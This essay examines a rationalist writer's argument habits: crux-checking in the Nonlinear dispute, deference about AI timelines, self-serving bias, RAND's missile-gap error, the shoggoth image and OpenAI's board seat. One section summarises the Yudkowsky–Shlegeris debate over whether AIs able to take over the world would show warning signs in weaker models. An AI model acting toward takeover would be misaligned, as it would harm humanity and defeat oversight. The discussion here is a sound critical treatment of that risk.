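Some of these habits also work in writing, without a facilitator or an agreement to use the method. After a critical post about Nonlinear, an organisation in the effective altruism community, Nonlinear asked readers to reserve judgement, saying that many important claims in the post were false or extremely misleading. Tyre, posting as Elityre on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that it should take less than an hour to list the claims it disputed, even if gathering the evidence took many days. Readers could then say which claims were cruxes for them, and Nonlinear would know which to refute first.

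He added that putting off the list suggested that Nonlinear might be getting its story straight. This is the weaker part of the comment, since an innocent organisation also has reason to be slow when one careless entry would damage its credibility on all the others. But the list would have helped both sides. Readers would have known from numbered denials exactly what to look for when the evidence arrived, and they can't do much with a general request to reserve judgement.

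In the same controversy, Tyre wrote a long paraphrase of Holly, a commenter who was critical of how the accusations were playing out, and asked her to correct any misunderstanding. As he understood her, the post's author was applying specific norms of integrity that many readers didn't share. Those readers would miss what the author considered serious and conclude only that Nonlinear was bad, perhaps because of behaviour common in other organisations. He compared this to a country with so many laws that everyone is technically a criminal and the police can choose whom to punish. He also stated what he took to be the author's crux, the one element without which the author would not have prioritised the matter. A reader could accept Holly's worry and still think the author had a good case, which is hard to see when everyone is simply for or against Nonlinear.

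In comments from 2026, Tyre discussed how Eliezer Yudkowsky and Buck Shlegeris argue with each other. Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. In that review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he recommended the book to general readers but was not persuaded of its thesis. He expected that powerful but less than superintelligent AI would come first, change the world considerably and give people many chances to reduce the danger. As he understood them, Yudkowsky and Soares thought such changes would not affect the outcome. He called this the core disagreement, so he had at least identified his own crux.

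Yudkowsky had used a story about a dragon to argue that the danger would remain even if AI improved gradually, because there is a crucial change between AIs that can't take over and AIs that can. Shlegeris wanted to examine that gradual scenario on its own terms and ask whether people would have seen the same strange behaviour in weaker models if they had looked harder. The LessWrong question *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes his complaint that the people he was arguing with "constantly vacillate" between saying something is true and saying it would be true even if progress were gradual.

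Tyre thought that Yudkowsky kept reasserting his overall picture in this exchange and didn't engage with a narrow point that he had raised himself. Tyre would have been satisfied if Yudkowsky had argued that the point was irrelevant, or had plainly declined to discuss it for that reason. He objected to Yudkowsky moving between the narrow and broad questions without saying whether Shlegeris was wrong or merely off the subject. Tyre had not reread the whole thread and warned that he might be missing something crucial.

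Distinguishing false points from irrelevant ones is another use of the crux check. Someone who hears "that's false" has reason to offer more evidence on the same point, while someone who hears "that wouldn't change my mind" knows to try a different one. An arguer who calls his own earlier point irrelevant can no longer use it as support.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, saying that most of the times they had seen him do this, he had already written some 50,000 words or more on why he thought it wasn't worth answering specific objections from people who had no solution to the central problems. Tyre agreed that Yudkowsky had done the work to justify this stance, but said that whether a given point addresses a central problem is a judgement call. The person making the narrow point sometimes hasn't understood the main difficulty, but sometimes they have and the other person is being obtuse.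 *Contra Collier on IABIED*, by a writer at MIRI, makes a serious argument for Yudkowsky's side of the underlying question. It argues that lessons from weaker systems may be useful but don't amount to real experience with AIs strong enough to take over the world. The LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* defends the book but shares Tyre's concern about manners, complaining that Yudkowsky often talks forcefully in comment threads and visibly doesn't listen much.

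The commenter also thought Shlegeris was the ruder of the two, because he had often said that he wanted Yudkowsky to have much less power. The commenter paraphrased his review as a worry that the book was good enough to give its authors more power, which would cancel much of the benefit. The review is milder than that. Shlegeris had reservations about Yudkowsky and Soares as public representatives of AI safety, but wrote that he didn't know whether more prominence for them would be good or bad.

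Tyre did not think it rude to oppose someone's influence openly. In his view, if you believe a person's actions are bad for the world, it is legitimate to want them to have less power, and saying so publicly lets others assess the claim and your judgement in making it. He thought it far worse to pose as someone's friend and ally while secretly telling people not to empower them. He accepted that open opposition frustrates its target and makes conversation harder. Shlegeris also owes the community reasons it can check, by Tyre's rule about influencing others.

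Tyre said he was relying on public information and expected the other commenter to know more than he did. He also questioned whether this "gossipy litigation" helped anyone or only made the dispute more heated. His doubt seems justified, since readers could decide which man was ruder without learning whether weaker models would have shown the warning signs Shlegeris asked about.

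## Deference and social pressure in beliefs about AI risk

Hardly anyone has a track record of predicting when very powerful AI will arrive, so people rely heavily on one another's opinions. In early 2025, Tyre argued with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored many newcomers to AI safety, about whether people do this too much.

Landau-Taylor (2025) prompted the discussion with *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a Palladium magazine article arguing that campaigners against AI had only accelerated its development and were on track to do so again. In the LessWrong thread of the same title, one commenter agreed with the article that arguments for short AI timelines are "essentially vibes-based". AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of capability, and people usually call them short if they are under about ten years. Another commenter thought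 the arguments were weaker than their supporters assume, but good enough to act on. Benson-Tilsen replied that legitimate reasons for short timelines do exist, but that many people who recite them never tried to work out the answer and picked up the reasons only after they already held the view.

Tyre disputed this. He thought it was normal to change one's mind because of other people's arguments, and believed that most people check whether those arguments seem true. Most of his own views on timelines came from other people's ideas, but he had thought about them. Benson-Tilsen flatly denied that people were checking. He said you could tell because they couldn't have an interesting conversation about it, and had no examples that stood up to questioning, no open questions and no sensible cruxes. He was sceptical of Tyre in particular.

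Tyre said he endorsed personal call-outs like this one. He said that o1 and o3, OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering, had greatly reduced his uncertainty. He also offered a bet and asked what he should do differently. Benson-Tilsen answered, "Actually doubt, and then think it through," but allowed that Tyre might have done so already.

In their exchange, Tyre and Benson-Tilsen treated originating an argument, evaluating it and repeating its conclusion as one thing. A student who has checked Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes for gaps can vouch for the result without having invented the proof, unlike a student who only memorised the result for an exam. In his first comment, Benson-Tilsen faulted people for not originating their arguments, which is no fault if they evaluated them. In his reply to Tyre, he made the more serious charge that they hadn't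 evaluated the arguments either. Whether they had is a factual question about a lot of people, and both men were relying on their impressions.

Conversation is a reasonable but imperfect test, since someone with a sound private belief may discuss it badly and someone who has memorised the standard rebuttals may discuss it well. It is harder to fake a response to an unfamiliar example, such as one Benson-Tilsen has offered in his comments. Search engines were a huge jump in what computers could do. If you ignore where the text comes from, a machine that couldn't write a poem could suddenly produce one by Billy Collins. Anyone who expects superintelligence because AI's capabilities keep growing should be able to explain why that jump wasn't a sign of it.

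A third participant answered Tyre more substantively, saying that o1 and o3 were evidence of superhuman performance at tasks that are short, easy to check and don't need much new thinking, but that it was less clear the same training would work for all of science and engineering. AI's progress since then is evidence about who had the better forecast, but it can't show who had thought for themselves in 2025, because anyone who copied a correct forecast would also have been right.

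Another commenter pointed out that most people rely on vibes for almost every belief they can't easily verify, and that this often works well. Benson-Tilsen broadly agreed, but thought vibes were an especially bad basis for beliefs about timelines, because the field is so uncertain and the answer affects so many decisions. He had talked to more than five funders about enhancing human intelligence, and all of them had told him it didn't matter because timelines were short.

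Elsewhere Benson-Tilsen compared his situation to the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which tested whether a subject would go along with actors who gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines. In his version, the subject takes the card home, and strangers and housemates all agree that the short line is long. The comparison holds only if he is the one reading the card correctly. He also guessed that his timelines would have seemed fairly normal fifteen years earlier to people worried about AI. If he is right, the group's views have changed since then, but either new evidence or an information cascade could explain the change.

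Benson-Tilsen's partner in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* had adopted shorter timelines after o1 and the AI 2027 report, which argued that AI could be on course for superintelligence without improving steadily at everything. When Benson-Tilsen said "argue or update", the partner wanted to see whether the view could be defended or would "once again prove highly variable based on who I talk to". Other people could try this by writing down their estimates before and after a conversation, along with any argument that was new to them. If an estimate keeps changing without new arguments, it probably depends on who they are talking to.

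### Saying whom you defer to

Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in November 2025 with *The problem of graceful deference*. Nobody can be an expert on most of the questions they care about, so he looked for ways to make deference less harmful. His main proposal was that people should say when they are deferring and to whom.

He used himself as an example. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, he explained how it might help make AI safe. He now wishes he had first said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, because it seemed interesting and because he himself knew maths. He thinks deference to Yudkowsky led people to put too much into technical research and too little into convincing the world not to build dangerous AI. If they had kept naming Yudkowsky as their reason, listeners could have examined his arguments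 or checked whether he really held the view. Benson-Tilsen would like people with short timelines to name those they defer to as well, so that he could criticise a particular person's position instead of "taking potshots at an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, objected that people who meant to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts in its strategy themselves. He had argued at the time against some of Yudkowsky's choices, such as the belief that a small, careful team could win a race to build AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposed that deference too, and was pointing out that it had gone badly even though he considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject. Dai conceded that he had partly misunderstood, but the post did say that people could have avoided the failure by saying that they were deferring, without deferring any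 less. That seems too optimistic, because saying so would have stopped listeners from mistaking one opinion for fifty, but somebody would still have had to do the neglected work.

Dai also asked why people had deferred, and whether being paid by an organisation Yudkowsky founded was part of the reason. Benson-Tilsen agreed that wanting to defer is human nature, and part of how people stay aligned with their group. He said he had seen being paid as more of an obligation not to defer.

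Benson-Tilsen's follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, discusses a norm in some communities that you must either debate someone who contradicts you or change your mind. People who are deferring can't defend the view themselves, so the norm tempts them to fake a position. If you are deferring to Carol, he suggests saying that her view makes sense to you and that she has answered her critics so far, so anyone who wants to convince you should debate her. You can also have cruxes about Carol herself. If he had an opinion on whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, he would probably be deferring to an expert. Arguments about genetics wouldn't move him much, but he could change his mind if he learned that the expert's plausible-sounding arguments had often turned out to be wrong.

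He also advises people who adjust their probabilities for others' opinions to share their independent impressions too. A forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Broad timelines* does something like this "to avoid deference cascades", giving figures somewhat closer to a non-deferring view. Adjusting for other people's views would make the range a bit wider and the median later. The forecaster found it hard to fully separate the independent view from the adjusted one, because the original view came from talking to many people.

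Tyre's private beliefs would benefit from the same label. When someone reports short timelines as a private belief, the listener can't tell a researcher's hard-to-explain judgement from a borrowed one. Suppose ten people report that belief, and seven add that they are following Alice or Bob, who are not among the ten. The listener has at most five separate judgements to consider, and fewer if Bob got his from Alice. But repeating well-known names may attract even more deference to them, and someone who absorbed a view from a whole office over several years would find it hard to say whom they are following.

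### When bias pays

People may not want to discover where their beliefs came from. In a LessWrong note that he offered as "a frame to try on", Tyre supposed that most failures of rationality are self-serving and effective. On this view, everyone is constantly negotiating for their own interests, and biased reasoning helps by making their claims sound better to others and to themselves. Trying to overcome these biases therefore weakens a person's bargaining position. This view contradicts the rationalist slogan that rationality is "systematized winning".

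Tyre thought the value of accurate reasoning depended on a person's goals. It helps in physics, maths and philosophy, in finance for those clever enough to make a lot of money at it, and in finding policies that improve overall welfare. People who mainly want resources for themselves and don't work in a technical field succeed mostly by getting others on their side, so bias is more useful to them. Ideally, a person would reason accurately where it matters and stay biased everywhere else, if they could manage it.

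One commenter doubted that bias helps people even in ordinary life, because it leads them to deceive and manipulate others, who watch for such behaviour and remember it. The commenter also argued that if part of your mind has to convince the rest, part of you probably wants something else, and you will choose better if you know what it is. Another, who had waited tables in Washington, found that honestly recommending the best wine, even a cheaper one, usually earned more in tips over a night. But someone argued that motivated reasoning escapes detection because the people doing it believe they are being honest.

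A different objection was that much motivated reasoning has no audience. A man who has been playing the computer game Civilization all evening tells himself at ten o'clock that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter, even though he isn't negotiating with anybody. People also make excuses when an apology would obviously serve them better. These examples count against the premise that most bias is socially advantageous, though some of it could still be.

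Tyre's division between fields is hardest to maintain in AI safety. The work requires accuracy about how dangerous AI is and when it will arrive, but people's salaries and friendships may depend on what they believe about these questions. An employee of an AI company has a reason to believe the danger is manageable, and someone at a safety organisation has a reason to believe it is urgent. Neither can easily keep the bias out of their work, because that is where it would benefit them.

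Asking such people whether they are biased may not reveal much. *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues that stubborn irrationality often protects a person's solution to a social problem and distorts their reasoning when they try to examine it. One example is a clingy partner who gets clingier when someone points out the problem.

A test chosen in advance is harder to distort. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes a check for 2028, in case the situation still feels basically as it did when the post appeared. Its author guessed that people would then say timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but powerful AI was still just around the corner. A friend had compared this to a Shepard tone, an auditory illusion in which a sound seems to rise forever. The author admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today",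 and without one almost anyone could decide the test didn't apply to them. Tyre later called the Shepard tone a great analogy for a picture of the next decade that he considered about 25 per cent likely. He added that even in that case AI would dramatically transform one industry after another.

### RAND and the missile gap

Tyre's blog essay "RAND needed the 'say oops' skill" is about an earlier group of clever people trying to prevent a catastrophe. In the late 1950s, American planners believed that the Soviet Union had more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. The Army and Navy estimated about 40, roughly level with the American force. The Air Force and its Strategic Air Command estimated as many as 1,000. As War on the Rocks recounts, John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961, new satellite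 photographs showed that the Soviets had four.

Tyre drew on *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked at RAND. Ellsberg recalled that most of his colleagues went on studying how vulnerable American bombers were, while questioning whether a new estimate was reliable. Tyre thought they had failed to "say oops", by which he meant noticing a mistaken belief, admitting it and rebuilding one's plans. He asked what people in AI safety would do if a belief their plans rested on turned out to be false, and suggested rehearsing for that moment.

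The services' estimates matched their interests. A big Soviet force justified more money for the Air Force, while a small one made the Army and Navy's conventional forces more important. This could explain why one estimate was 25 times the other. But it can't explain why the lower one was still ten times too high, since the Army and Navy would have benefited from the true figure. They must have shared some other source of error with the Air Force, perhaps the assumption that the Soviets were building missiles as fast as they could.

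RAND's response is harder to judge. A commenter noted that by 1960 the Soviets had 1,605 nuclear warheads and submarines that could fire short-range missiles at coastal cities, so RAND's fears were perhaps only a few years premature. Tyre himself had left a note in the essay asking about Soviet bombers. According to Ellsberg, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter had always said his findings allowed for bomber and submarine attacks, so he was not inventing an excuse after the photographs arrived. But Ellsberg thought the danger Wohlstetter described had never existed either.

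That suggests how to detect social pressure in such a case. An analyst who had said before 1961 that bombers alone justified the work had a reason to continue, but one who first thought of bombers after learning there were only four missiles was more likely protecting a career. It would also be a sign of social pressure if analysts disputed the photographs after years of accepting much weaker evidence for hundreds of missiles.

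Tyre considered the episode only weak evidence about AI safety and wasn't very worried, because many people around him had already changed their minds about something major, such as religion. This may be less reassuring than he thought, because a person would lose little among rationalists by giving up religion, but could lose their job and many of their friends by deciding that AI is not very dangerous.

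### The shoggoth

Some people depict a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, often with a smiley-face mask for its polite manner. A critic whom Tyre quoted in a reply complained that the drawing, with its long rows of sharp teeth, is designed to be frightening and disgusting, although nobody knows that the models are "creepy and dangerous on the inside". The critic called it propaganda and saw its popularity as a small sign of groupthink and fear. The critic added that people whose job is to understand the models shouldn't fill their heads with this image.

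Tyre told the critic that this was a valid point and that he appreciated the pushback on local groupthink. But he denied that the image was only propaganda, because it is based on a theoretical claim. The claim is that human thinking and values are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and that anything outside that part would be horrifying unless it were specifically friendly.

This explains why a thoughtful person might draw the monster, but it does not fully answer the critic. Even if human-like minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, developers don't pick one at random. They train models on enormous amounts of human writing, and people disagree about how human-like the result is. The claim about possible minds can't settle that disagreement, and drawing the monster means assuming that the result is alien.

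To measure how much the picture itself persuades people, researchers could give two groups the same written argument, illustrated with the monster for one group and a plain diagram for the other, and ask how likely it is that current models have dangerous goals. Any difference between the groups' answers would come from the picture. To look for pressure from colleagues, researchers could ask people in AI safety the same question twice, once anonymously and once under their own names. If the signed answers were gloomier, social pressure would be affecting what people say. If newcomers' anonymous answers also became gloomier after some months in the field, and the newcomers couldn't name anything they had learned about the models, social pressure would be affecting what they believe as well.

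### The OpenAI board seat

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The board later fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he was reinstated. In a private Slack discussion, someone gave Altman credit for having put effective altruists on the board, since doing so had ended up hurting him.

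Tyre thought a bargain would explain it just as well. He conjectured that OpenAI had traded a board seat for the grant and, more importantly, for Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He thought the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit talented people and averted what might have been loud criticism from effective altruists, an influential movement that might otherwise have persuaded many people that building such AI was wrong. He would have bet at even odds that Altman was tracking the movement as a threat to OpenAI's public image, though he didn't know whether the grant alone had made the difference.

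One commenter pointed out that Altman was co-chair of the board when the grant was made and became chief executive two years later. This doesn't rule out a bargain, since a co-chair can offer a board seat, but Tyre can't assume that Altman was running the company and planned it alone. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected that Tyre was singling out Altman as uniquely Machiavellian. He thought the community's intense interest in particular people and companies came more from "savannah-brained tribalism" than from a level-headed analysis of what was important and could be changed.

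Tyre answered that he was trying to understand what had happened before deciding what to do about it. If his story was right, effective altruists had lessons to learn from how they had dealt with OpenAI. He asked whether Gietelink Oldenziel thought the story was false, or accurate but missing something important, and said that calling it naive or tribal didn't help anyone form a better one. He applied a similar standard to Yudkowsky's dispute with Shlegeris. He accepted that Yudkowsky's critics might all be poisoned by groupthink, but thought it shameful to say so without addressing their specific objections.

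The charge of tribalism is still worth testing. Tyre could ask himself whether he would still call the trade a bargain for silence if a company he admired had made it. Gietelink Oldenziel could say what evidence would convince him that there was a bargain.

The endorsement could have quietened critics whether or not Altman intended it to. Historians could compare what effective altruists said about OpenAI before and after the grant with what they said about DeepMind, a rival laboratory, over the same years. If only criticism of OpenAI fell, and it fell most among people who depended on Open Philanthropy for money, that would support Tyre's account. Historians would need private letters and notes to tell whether those people had changed their minds or only stopped talking. The last Tyre had heard, Karnofsky considered the grant one of Open Philanthropy's best, but a grantmaker who got a board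 seat could sincerely think that whether or not the grant had silenced anyone.
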